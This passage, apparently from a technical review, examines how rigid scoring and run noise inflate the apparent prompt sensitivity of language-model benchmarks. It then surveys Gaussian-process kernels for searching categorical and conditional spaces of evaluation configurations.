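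Scoring by matching words has a similar weakness. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", the answer gets half marks under the word-overlap score that Hua and colleagues used for one benchmark.

### What "Flaw or Artifact?" found

Hua and colleagues tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used GPT-4o to paraphrase prompts into 12 templates that varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested reply format. They always took each model's most probable next token instead of sampling at random.

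Three of the six benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond, were multiple-choice tests, on which the team scored the open models by log-likelihood. They scored NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, by word overlap. For MATH, a program extracted the final expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference. They then rescored the answers to all five with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and judged whether the two answers matched. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no established scoring program, so they used only the Gemini judge.

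Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Three templates at chance level and nine at 90% would produce about that standard deviation. With the judge, the mean was 90.3% and the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't differ by that much. It may be a slip for 1.7.)

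Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and computed the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. A value of 1 means every template gives the same ranking.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
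| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns of figures. Adding the proprietary models raises the correlation partly because they score well above the open ones under any template. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the three multiple-choice tests, the ranking of the four open models still changed considerably between templates. The MATH result also supports the argument, by showing that a careful program can be as stable as a judge.

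Better training doesn't seem to be the main explanation. For the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%. But if scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.8 across 12 templates implies a gap of about six points between the best and worst, which could matter in elicitation.

Three students also marked a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. They agreed closely with the judge. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. Hua and colleagues present this as evidence of stability, but on the other 27%, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, the share was 48%.

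The study also provides little evidence about nearby prompts, because its templates are whole rewrites. It doesn't measure whether two formats that differ by one atomic change get similar scores. Nobody appears to have repeated Sclar and colleagues' monotonicity test with a judge.

### Scoring faults in newer evaluations

Rigid scoring still affects newer models' results. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a wrong hint in the prompt misleads a model. On a synthetic set of questions, the scoring program marked 154 of 400 answers correct without the hint and none of 400 with it. Every answer marked wrong was in fact right but ended in a citation marker that the prompt had asked for. Deleting the marker raised both scores to 400 of 400, which eliminated the 38.5-point difference.

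In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics problems, light repairs to the answer format raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Models whose output was already clean gained nothing. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a large difference within one model family: a pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in 97.6% of EuroLLM 1.7B's replies on ARC-Challenge, but in none of EuroLLM 9B's.

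*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One benchmark stopped generation at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it gave its answer. Fixing this and related settings recovered 85.9 points. Switching answer-extraction programs changed one score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3 points. Scoring faults in this audit were usually small and occasionally very large, so they explain a few extreme spreads better than they explain moderate differences everywhere.

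Some current models show almost no sensitivity to the prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier reasoning models answered 97% to 99% of questions from a law-school admission test correctly, whether they received no special instructions, an expert persona or a prescribed format. However, a better prompt could have raised these scores by at most three percentage points.

### EconEvals and the choice of variants

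Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, report an even smaller effect of the prompt. They asked six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and calculated the interest rate implied by each model's choices. Across 36 versions of the prompt, differences between models explained 97.9% of the variance in this rate. The prompt version explained 0.31%, which wasn't statistically significant.

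However, the versions differed only in an added sentence giving the user's name, with 36 different names. The instruction, the format and the wording of the choice stayed the same. After differences between the models are accounted for, 2.1% of the variance remains, spread over 210 degrees of freedom. The names account for 35 of these, so chance alone would give them about 0.35% of the variance. The result is therefore good evidence that a name has no consistent effect across these models, but it is not evidence about changes of wording or layout.

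The 97.9% also depends on how much the models differ from one another. Variance between models is irrelevant to someone searching for the best configuration of a single model, and differences between prompts could matter a lot within the remaining 2.1%. The implied interest rate measures a preference, so it can't show how a prompt affects a model's ability.

### When a lenient judge is the wrong tool

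Replacing a scoring program with a model raises the question of whether that model is itself sensitive to prompts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items, giving each item under two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. They also repeated the identical instructions to see how often a judge disagreed with itself. Their measure is

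agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical repeats.

If a judge giving a yes-or-no verdict answers yes with probability a under one wording and b under the other, the expected change in agreement is −(a − b)². A shift from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers agreement by 9 percentage points, and a complete reversal, from 1 to 0, lowers it by 100.

Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five, and by 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true. The drop was 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses and 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages. After the team adjusted for similarities between models from the same vendor, only the drops for coherence and truth clearly exceeded the two-point threshold for a meaningful effect. Reducing the coherence ratings to high or low shrank that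 drop to 7.4 points.

Hua and colleagues gave their judge a different task from these. It had a reference answer to compare with, which makes judging easier. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the wording of the judge's prompt made little difference when the judge compared short answers with a reference. The best judge's verdicts correlated with human ones at 0.85, compared with 0.22 for exact matching. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the mean scores barely changed.

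A judge's sensitivity to its own instructions also does limited harm in a search if the evaluator uses the same instruction throughout. The instruction may shift the scores, but it doesn't create differences between configurations unless the shift depends on their outputs. A judge's random disagreement with itself is harder to avoid. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its coherence rating 99.8% of the time through a direct connection but only 68.4% of the time inside an agent harness that sent the items in batches.

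A good judge can also hide a real failure. A correct answer in the wrong format still shows the ability if a person will read it, but the format is part of the task if a program has to execute the answer. *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025) reports an agent's tool-call scores under two rules. The agent scored 30.8% for function names and 23.1% for arguments when the rule required exact matches, and 71.4% and 64.3% when it gave credit for at least one matching function or argument. The looser rule can give credit to a call with a wrong argument, which may do nothing or do the wrong thing.

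Tools can also create sensitivity to wording that no scoring rule can remove. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models questions under five wordings, with and without tools. For each pair of models, they measured how much the difference in accuracy varied across wordings. In questions about molecules, this spread was typically 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's output, and 17 points when the model had to decide whether to call the tool. Qwen3-8B, for example, called an atom-counting tool under four wordings and answered correctly, but under the fifth it counted in prose instead and got the answer wrong. The effect depended on the scaffold, since the researchers detected no such widening with the models' native tool-calling interface.

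The same study partly supports the scoring explanation. For questions about graphs, reading the letter after an added answer line instead of at the very start of the reply cut the median spread from 25 points to 5. It changed almost nothing for molecules or music. The cause was also not always the one in the worked example above, because two of the models put nearly all their probability on the letters and still became much more stable with the answer line.

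Evaluators can keep both kinds of information by recording strict and lenient scores separately. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) similarly records whether a pattern-matching program or a model judged each answer.

### Dividing the variance

To find out how much of the variation comes from prompts, an evaluator can run several prompts on the same tasks several times each. Let Y be 1 if the model passes task i under prompt v in run r, and 0 otherwise. Then

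Y = overall mean + item effect + prompt effect + interaction + run noise.

The item and prompt effects are main effects, and the interaction is the extra amount by which a prompt helps or hurts on a particular item. Run noise is the variation that remains between runs when nothing else changes. If these parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance.

Suppose there are four tasks and two prompts, with these chances of passing:

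| Task | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Prompt 1 scores 0.05 above the overall mean. On task B it scores 0.3 above the task's average, so the interaction there is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. The interaction variance is the average of the squared interactions over all cells, and the run variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the cells.

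| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.1025 | 41.4% |
| Prompt | 0.0025 | 1.0% |
| Interaction | 0.0225 | 9.1% |
| Run | 0.1200 | 48.5% |
| Total | 0.2475 | 100% |

A real evaluator sees only passes and failures, and has to estimate these chances from repeated runs. The evaluator estimates the run variance from the variation within each cell. Averaging a cell's runs leaves some of that variance, equal to the run variance divided by the number of runs, so the evaluator subtracts this amount from the apparent interaction.

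This correction is impossible with one run per cell. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the same method to benchmarks with model judges, warns that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor". If many prompts behaved like the two in the example and each were run only once, 58.6% of the variance would appear to come from changing the prompt, although prompts and interactions account for only 10.1%.

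Shares of the variance in single answers can mislead in the other direction too. A surrogate predicts a score averaged over N tasks and R runs, and all prompts face the same tasks, so the item effects cancel. The variance between the prompts' measured scores is

prompt variance + interaction variance / N + run variance / (N × R).

With 89 tasks like those in the example and one run of each, the variance comes to 0.0041. The prompt effect makes up 61% of it, the interaction 6% and run noise 33%. Five runs per task reduce run noise to 9%. A prompt effect that explains only 1% of the variance in single answers corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 points between prompts, which is well worth searching for.

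### Measurements on models from 2025 and 2026

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) divided the variance this way for 200 MMLU questions, using four prompts, three models, three temperatures and eight runs. The terms involving prompts made up 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average score, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts. Messing had left out a fifth prompt, which didn't ask for a letter, because a length limit cut off many of the replies before the answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%, so one scoring decision can determine whether a model looks sensitive to prompts.

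Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report much less reassuring results in *Brittlebench*. Changing prompts with typing errors, added characters, extra context and paraphrases accounted for about half the variance in correctness for most open models and over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But they used a single run, so they describe the prompt's share as an upper bound, for the reason the worked example shows.

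Many of their changes are also ones that no evaluator would try to raise a score. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, the worst word-level change, such as a typing error, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. The open models also lost little to paraphrases, with average losses of at most 1.2 points. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points to its worst paraphrase, so wording still matters for at least one strong model.

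Run noise varies a lot between models. On a code benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations from 0.59 to 0.95, where the intraclass correlation is the share of variance due to stable differences between items. Run noise therefore accounted for 5% to 41% of the variance, so the number of repeats needed differs between models.

Noise doesn't explain all effects of wording, though. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected 20 genes from the same data under two similar prompts. Some models' selections differed greatly between the prompts, even when repeated runs of each prompt gave nearly the same list.

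Scaffolds can add variance as well. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 trials on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that the interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the scaffold that suits one model best may not suit another.

### The correlation that a surrogate sees

Scoring faults and noise both make neighbouring configurations look less alike than they are. Suppose the true scores of prompts have a standard deviation of τ and neighbours have a true correlation of ρ. A scoring fault takes d points off a random share q of the prompts, and run noise has a standard deviation of σ. The correlation between the measured scores of neighbours is then

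ρτ² / (τ² + q(1 − q)d² + σ²).

Suppose τ is 5 points, ρ is 0.8, and a fault lowers the score of one prompt in ten by 40 points. With one run per task, the run noise is 3.7 points, as in the 89-task example.

| Scoring | Runs per task | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 1 | 0.11 |
| Faulty | 5 | 0.12 |
| Repaired | 1 | 0.52 |
| Repaired | 5 | 0.72 |

A Gaussian process fitted to the faulty scores would probably learn a very short lengthscale, so its predictions for untested prompts would stay close to the overall mean. Repeating the runs hardly helps, because the same fault recurs each time. Repairing the scoring helps far more and may take almost no work, since an evaluator who has kept the models' full replies can rescore them without running new tests. If a length limit or a stop sequence has cut off the answers, however, the model has to generate them again.

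The formula assumes that faults are random. In practice, they may depend on a recorded setting, such as the requested reply format. A surrogate that takes this setting as an input could learn to predict the faults, but the search would then favour prompts that suit the scoring program, which may not be the ones under which the model performs best.

Dealing with run noise requires more runs, or at least a noise term in the surrogate. The differences that remain after scoring more leniently and accounting for run noise are real ruggedness, and the kernel has to describe them. The missed tool calls that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski observed are among these differences, because a more lenient scorer can't supply information that the model never requested.

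## The case for Gaussian processes with kernels for categorical and conditional settings

A Gaussian process can work in a discrete space, because what it needs is a correlation for every pair of configurations, with all the correlations mutually consistent. An evaluator can supply these for templates and scaffolds just as well as for learning rates. People who favour Gaussian processes therefore try to describe ruggedness in a discrete space with the kernel, and much of their research is about designing kernels that can do this.

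### Which similarities are valid

Take any set of configurations and multiply their scores by any weights a₁, a₂ and so on. Under the model, the weighted sum is a random quantity, so its variance can't be negative:

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0.

A kernel is valid, or positive semi-definite, if the variance it implies for a weighted sum of scores is never negative, whatever the configurations and weights. Plausible similarities can fail this condition. Suppose an evaluator assigns a correlation of 0.9 to templates A and B, 0.9 to B and C, and 0 to A and C. If each score has a variance of 1, then A's score minus B's score plus C's score has a variance of 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6.

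Valid kernels are easy to build from simpler ones, because the sum or product of two valid kernels is also valid. An evaluator can also use any rule to map each configuration to a point in Euclidean space, then apply a standard kernel such as the squared exponential to the distances between the points.

### One-hot encoding

The most common rule of this kind is one-hot encoding. It turns a choice among eight templates into eight columns, with a 1 in the column of the chosen template and 0 in the rest. If column i has lengthscale ℓᵢ, the squared-exponential kernel gives two different templates i and j the correlation

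ρᵢⱼ = exp(−1/(2ℓᵢ²)) × exp(−1/(2ℓⱼ²)).

Carpintero Perez, Da Veiga and Garnier (2025), in *A reproducible comparative study of categorical kernels for Gaussian process regression*, point out that this formula can represent few correlation structures. Each correlation is a product of one number per template, so ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ always equals ρ₁₂ρ₃₄. If templates 1 and 2 are paraphrases with a correlation of 0.9, and so are templates 3 and 4, then ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ is 0.81, and at least one template from the first pair must have a correlation of 0.9 or more with one from the second. The encoding therefore can't describe two unrelated families of paraphrases.

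### Counting matches

The overlap kernel, also called the Hamming kernel, works directly with the categories. It adds up the settings on which two configurations agree:

k(x, x′) = s² Σₚ λₚ [xₚ = x′ₚ].

The bracket is 1 if the values of setting p match and 0 otherwise, and the weights λₚ are non-negative and add up to 1. *Bayesian Optimisation over Multiple Continuous and Categorical Inputs* (Ru, Alvi and colleagues, 2019) uses equal weights in CoCaBO, a method for spaces with both numerical and categorical settings. *Framework and Benchmarks for Combinatorial and Mixed-variable Bayesian Optimization* (Dreczkowski, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2023) gives the version with one weight per setting. Carpintero Perez and colleagues group CoCaBO's kernel with the invalid ones, which seems to be a mistake. Each bracket is the dot product of two one-hot vectors, so it is a valid kernel, and so is the weighted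 sum.

The overlap kernel models the score as a sum of main effects, with no interactions. Casmopolitan, a later method, exponentiates that kernel's weighted sum of matches. Apart from a constant factor, the result is a product kernel, in which a mismatch on setting p multiplies the correlation by a number cₚ between 0 and 1. This kernel can model interactions of every order.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose the evaluator expects scores around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and has tested three of the four combinations of two templates with a tool on or off. Template A scored 40% without the tool and 50% with it, and template B scored 45% without it. If the tests have no noise, the predictions for template B with the tool are:

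| Kernel | Predicted score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 55% | 0 points |
| Product, c = 0.8 for both settings | 52% | 3.6 points |
| Product, c = 0.2 for both settings | 43% | 9.6 points |

The overlap kernel excludes interactions between settings, so a surrogate that uses it predicts with no uncertainty that template B with the tool will score 55%, which is template B's 45% plus the tool's ten points. If the tool works badly with template B, the surrogate can only model the discrepancy as noise.

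Under the product kernel, c also determines how much of the expected variation between configurations comes from interactions between settings. With three on/off settings and c = 0.8, main effects make up 90% of the expected variation, two-way interactions 10%, and the three-way interaction 0.4%. With c = 0.2, the shares are 55%, 37% and 8%. Lowering c in this kernel therefore means both lower correlations and stronger interactions, although a real space can have one without the other.

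Numerical settings need a kernel of their own, and Ru and colleagues discuss how to combine the two. Let kₕ be the overlap kernel for the categories and kₓ an ordinary kernel for, say, the learning rate. Under the sum kₕ + kₓ, every template has the same learning-rate curve, shifted up or down. Under the product kₕkₓ, the curve can change shape from one template to another, but two configurations with no category in common have a correlation of zero, which is likely to happen early in a search. CoCaBO therefore mixes them:

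k = (1 − λ)(kₕ + kₓ) + λkₕkₓ,

with λ between 0 and 1, either fixed at 0.5 or fitted to the data.

### Values that nobody has tested

All of these match-based kernels treat every untested template alike, even a close paraphrase of a tested one. Suppose the scores of any two templates have a correlation of 0.5, and the evaluator has tested seven of the eight templates without noise, keeping everything else fixed. The predicted score for the eighth lies 87.5% of the way from the prior mean to the average of the seven, and its standard deviation is 7.5 points, down from a prior value of 10.

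Nested kernels fix this by sorting the categories into groups and using one correlation within groups and another between them. If paraphrases have a correlation of 0.9, one noise-free test of a template reduces the standard deviation for its paraphrase from 10 points to 4.4. With a correlation of 0.5, it would fall only to 8.7.

Carpintero Perez and colleagues compared 23 categorical kernels on 42 datasets. Nested kernels predicted best overall, while one-hot encoding and equal correlations predicted worst. Kernels with a separate correlation for every pair of categories, which need 28 parameters for eight templates, also did well but took hours to fit instead of minutes. The 42 datasets come from ten test functions, mostly engineering formulas, each used at several training sizes. In many of these functions, the categories are a few values of a continuous quantity, such as the radius of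 a borehole, so they have a hidden order that prompt templates may not have.

When the groups are unknown, Carpintero Perez and colleagues cluster the categories by the mean and standard deviation of their scores. On a beam-bending problem, this method recovered the true groups from nine training points per category, but only partly from three or six. Testing each of eight templates nine times would take 72 tests, more than twice the 30 that Lin and colleagues allow per search. An evaluator with only 30 tests would have to specify the families of paraphrases in advance or calculate similarities from the text of the prompts.

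### Why default values mislead

Conditional parameters raise a different problem, because a single call has no step limit to compare. The usual fix is to fill in a default. Suppose the step limits are 10, 30 and 100, the default is 10, and the product kernel multiplies the correlation by 0.64 for each mismatch. A single call then has a correlation of 0.64 with a tool loop limited to 10 steps, and 0.41 with one limited to 30.

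Now suppose the evaluator expected the single call to pass 40% of the 89 tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 points, but it passes only 25%. The formula for one tested neighbour then lowers the prediction to 32.1% for the 10-step loop and 34.9% for the 30-step loop. The surrogate now predicts a score almost three points higher for the longer limit because of a test that had no step limit.

Some fill values make sense. A single call behaves much like a tool loop that stops after one step, so filling the cell with 1 would give the surrogate accurate information about short loops. The number of workers in a planner has no such natural fill value.

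### Hutter and Osborne's construction

In *A Kernel for Hierarchical Parameter Spaces*, Hutter and Osborne (2013) avoid fill values by mapping each setting to a point that depends on whether the setting is active. An inactive setting maps to the origin. An active numerical value x between l and u maps to the point at angle πρx/(u − l) on a circle of radius ω around the origin, where ρ is between 0 and 1. An active category maps to a point at distance ω from the origin, with a different direction for each category.

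For a numerical setting, the distance between two configurations is then

- 0 if the setting is inactive in both,
- ω if it is active in only one,
- ω√(2 − 2cos(πρ(x − x′)/(u − l))) if it is active in both.

Every point on a circle is equally far from the centre, so a single call is equally far from tool loops with 10, 30 or 100 steps. ρ determines how much a setting's value matters compared with whether the setting is active. At ρ = 1/3, the lowest and highest values are as far apart as an active and an inactive setting.

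The last step is to apply any standard kernel to these distances, then add or multiply the results over all settings. The kernel is valid because the distances are ordinary distances between actual points, and a standard kernel is valid for any set of points. *Energy-aware frugal Bayesian optimization* (2026) still distinguishes the same three cases but uses a different formula for the distance.

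### Three configurations compared

Three configurations from the running example have the same template, four worked examples and no fine-tuning. The first is a single call. The second, a "default loop", has a limit of 10 steps, no self-check and one tool switched on. The third, a "long loop", has the same tool but a limit of 30 steps and a self-check. The flat kernel fills the single call's inactive cells with the default loop's values.

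Both kernels multiply over settings and, for simplicity, treat the step limit as a category. A setting that is active in both configurations but has different values multiplies the correlation by 0.64. If the setting is active in only one, the squared distance in Hutter and Osborne's kernel with ρ = 1 is half as large, so the factor is √0.64 = 0.8.

| Pair | Flat kernel with defaults | Conditional kernel |
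|---|---|---|
| Single call and default loop | 0.64 | 0.64 × 0.8⁵ = 0.21 |
| Single call and long loop | 0.64³ = 0.26 | 0.64 × 0.8⁵ = 0.21 |
| Default loop and long loop | 0.64² = 0.41 | 0.64² = 0.41 |

Under the flat kernel, a single call is more similar to the default loop than the two loops are to each other. The conditional kernel reverses this and puts the single call at the same distance from both loops. Leaving arbitrary values in the inactive cells would be even worse than filling in defaults, because two rows that record the same single call, one with the default loop's values and one with the long loop's, would have a correlation of only 0.41.

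The conditional kernel lowers the correlation between a tool loop and a single call for the difference in scaffold, and again for each of the five settings that only the loop has. An elaborate scaffold therefore looks unlike a simple one merely because it has more settings. Hutter and Osborne reduce this effect by letting ω shrink at lower levels of the hierarchy. If ω is half as large for the five settings, the correlation rises to 0.48 between the single call and either loop, and to 0.80 between the two loops.

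### Adding up over shared settings

Ma and Blaschko (2020), in *Additive Tree-Structured Covariance Function for Conditional Parameter Spaces in Bayesian Optimization*, arrange the settings in a tree. In the running example, the root would hold the prompt settings, and each scaffold would be a branch with its own settings. The covariance of two configurations is a sum over the nodes v that lie on both of their paths:

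k(x, x′) = Σᵥ kᵥ(xᵥ, x′ᵥ).

Each term is a valid kernel over the whole space because it multiplies a valid kernel for the settings at v by an indicator that both paths contain v. If the root and the branches each carry half of the variance, the single call has a correlation of 0.50 with each loop, and the loops have a correlation of 0.70 with each other. A test of a single call then gives the surrogate information about the prompt that it can use for every scaffold.

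However, this works only if a good template is equally good under every scaffold. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results cast doubt on that, because wording mattered far more when the model had to decide whether to call a tool. Ma and Blaschko suggest adding a product of the root's kernel and the branch's kernel where such interactions exist. They set the correlation between the interactions of different branches to zero, because overestimating it would make the surrogate's predictions worse. This is safer, but some of what the surrogate learns about the prompt under one scaffold is then not used to predict scores under the others.

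The tree also misses some overlaps. Tool loops and planners both have three tool switches, but the switches sit on separate branches. *Sample-Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Transfer Learning for Heterogeneous Search Spaces* (Deshwal, Cakmak and colleagues, 2024) instead groups settings by which spaces contain them, and adds up a kernel for every group that two configurations share. On the menu above, the groups would be the prompt settings, the tools, the step limit with the self-check, and the number of workers. The surrogate would then use what it learns about the prompt and the tools from loops to predict scores for planners, and vice versa. Deshwal and colleagues designed the kernel for reusing old experiments with different sets of settings, and they multiply it by an estimated correlation between the experiments.

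Some settings are related but not shared, such as the learning rates in LoRA and in full fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling All Response Surfaces in One for Conditional Search Spaces*, criticize the additive tree for ignoring such relations. Their method, AttnBO, represents each active setting by its identity, its value and the identity of its parent. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, converts a configuration's list of active settings into 32 numbers, and an ordinary kernel compares configurations using these numbers. However, the transformer has to learn which settings are related, and it has far more parameters than any kernel described so far.

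### How conditional kernels did in tests

In *A First Analysis of Kernels for Kriging-based Optimization in Hierarchical Search Spaces*, Zaefferer and Horn (2018) compared six kernels on a function of two variables, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ has an effect only when x₁ exceeds a threshold. They created 40 versions of the function by varying the threshold, the location of the optimum and the size of a jump at the threshold. They trained each surrogate on 10 random points, ran searches of 10 evaluations, and repeated everything 100 times.

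The kernel that ignored the hierarchy did worst overall in both prediction and search. Without a jump, an inactive x₂ is equivalent to x₂ = 0.5, and a kernel that learns its fill value did best. With a jump, Hutter and Osborne's kernel usually predicted better. Zaefferer and Horn recommend combining the two when it isn't known whether there is a jump. They didn't test a fixed default, so the experiment supports modelling the hierarchy but doesn't measure how much a poor fill value hurts performance.

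They also tried a simplified version of Hutter and Osborne's kernel that isn't always valid, and searches using it did about as well as those using the original. The noise term in a Gaussian process adds a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which can make a slightly invalid matrix valid. Strict validity may therefore matter less in practice than the theory suggests, at least for kernels that are nearly valid.

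Ma and Blaschko measured how much data a kernel saves by sharing information across branches. On a synthetic function with three binary choices, their kernel needed 24 observations to reach a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴, while separate Gaussian processes for each branch needed 44. With 20 observations, the kernel's error was about a hundredth of the separate processes' error. This is close to a best case, because the function is exactly additive and has no interactions that the kernel would fail to model.

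Their second, more realistic test was to compress a three-layer neural network by choosing between two compression methods for each of two layers and then tuning the chosen method. After 80 evaluations, the additive tree had significantly better results than random search, one-hot encoding and two other methods. It was not significantly better than SMAC, which uses a random forest (p = 0.17, over ten runs). One-hot encoding did worst in both searches.

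Deshwal and colleagues consider searches limited to 5 to 40 evaluations of a new problem, so their tests come closest to an evaluator's budget. They gave each search 30 old results from each related experiment and repeated it 100 times. On two problems of tuning machine-learning models, every method that used the old results beat both random search and ordinary Bayesian optimization. The kernel over shared settings did best on the larger problem when there were only 10 old results per experiment. With more, it fell behind both a surrogate that learned a fill value for each missing setting and one that used only the settings common to all the experiments.

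Li and colleagues report that AttnBO did as well with 100 observations as separate Gaussian processes did with 200, on a synthetic function like Ma and Blaschko's. It also had the best average rank on three conditional spaces for tuning machine-learning models, ahead of the additive tree. Those searches ran for 80 observations after the initial ones, so they don't show that a learned kernel works with 30 noisy tests.

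### Benchmarks with categorical settings

Ru and colleagues tested how well CoCaBO's kernel predicts after training on 250 points from each of six synthetic functions. The kernel had a higher average predictive likelihood than one-hot encoding on five of them, but only two of the differences were large compared with the standard errors. In searches of 200 steps, CoCaBO beat one-hot encoding, SMAC and other methods on almost all of the synthetic and machine-learning tasks. The tree-structured Parzen estimator, a density-based method, did relatively well when there were only 15 or 16 combinations of categories and clearly worse when there were many more.

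Dreczkowski and colleagues ran a larger and more independent comparison. They combined different surrogates, search methods and restrictions into 48 algorithms for six purely discrete tasks and 24 for four mixed tasks. Each run used 200 evaluations, and they did over 4,000 runs. No surrogate was best on every task. The overlap kernel, its product version, a kernel for strings and one based on distances to reference configurations were statistically tied, and the diffusion kernel did significantly worse.

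That last result is odd because the two kernels can represent the same correlations. Carpintero Perez and colleagues show that the diffusion kernel for unordered categories gives every pair of different values the same correlation, as does each factor of Casmopolitan's product kernel. The gap in performance therefore probably comes from how the software limits and fits the weights. When a paper reports that one kernel beats another, the difference may come from such details.

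Methods without a surrogate also won two of the six discrete tasks, antibody design and RNA folding. Only two of the algorithms that Dreczkowski and colleagues assembled had a significantly better average rank than both a genetic algorithm and simulated annealing. Surrogates that predicted held-out results better also tended to find better configurations, which may be the study's most useful finding for an evaluator. An evaluator can check how well a surrogate predicts held-out results from tests already done before using it to choose new ones.

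Match-based kernels remain standard for categories. *Bayesian Optimization for Mixed-Variable Problems in the Natural Sciences* (2026) and *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) both use kernels based on Hamming distance.

### Many weights and few tests

With the flat table's twelve weights and only 30 noisy tests, the predictions depend heavily on the prior. If every mismatch multiplies the correlation by 0.64, two configurations that differ in nine settings have a correlation of 0.02, and testing one gives almost no information about the other.

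Deshwal and colleagues use a prior under which typical lengthscales grow with the square root of the number of settings. If the lengthscale in this example grows by a factor of √12, the factor per mismatch rises to 0.96, and nine mismatches leave a correlation of 0.72. This keeps the surrogate usable with little data, but the smoothness comes from the prior. If small prompt changes move scores unpredictably, the surrogate will be overconfident until enough unexpected scores shorten the lengthscales.

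### Regions that differ in ruggedness

A single weight for the template also implies that the template matters equally everywhere. *Bayesian Optimization for Inhomogeneous Functions via Locally Adaptive Kernels* (2026) drops this assumption by repeatedly dividing the space into regions and fitting a kernel in each. In the running example, the obvious regions are the three scaffolds, each with its own weight for the template. But thirty tests would leave ten per scaffold, which is very few for estimating separate weights. A kernel built from decision trees, such as BARK's, also adapts to different regions.

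Casmopolitan searches only among configurations within a certain Hamming distance of the best one so far, and adjusts that distance as the search proceeds. The surrogate therefore has to be accurate only near the current best. In experiments by Dreczkowski and colleagues, algorithms with this restriction did better on average than those that searched the whole space. In elicitation, however, the restricted search might never reach a better scaffold, because changing the scaffold changes many settings at once.

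### Pass rates are not normal

The standard assumption of constant noise doesn't suit pass rates. Giving each test its own noise variance solves most of the problem at moderate pass rates. Sengupta and Wang do this, and Ma and Blaschko's formulas also allow it.

The normal approximation works less well for pass rates near zero, which are common in tests of dangerous capabilities. A configuration that passes none of 89 tasks has an estimated variance of zero, so the surrogate would treat the result as exact. Adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure gives a more sensible standard error of 1.1 points. But a normal prediction of 3% with a standard deviation of 4 points still puts almost a quarter of its probability below zero. An evaluator can avoid this by modelling the log-odds of passing and treating the number of passes as binomial. The predictions then have no exact formula, so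 the software has to approximate them.

### Finding the next configuration to test

The acquisition function has no gradient across discrete choices, so finding its maximum can take a lot of computation. The menu of 20,280 configurations is small enough for the evaluator to score every candidate. With 30 tests, this requires about 600,000 kernel values, a trivial amount of computation compared with running one agent. Scoring every candidate is infeasible in a space with over a trillion combinations, like the one that Sengupta and Wang searched.

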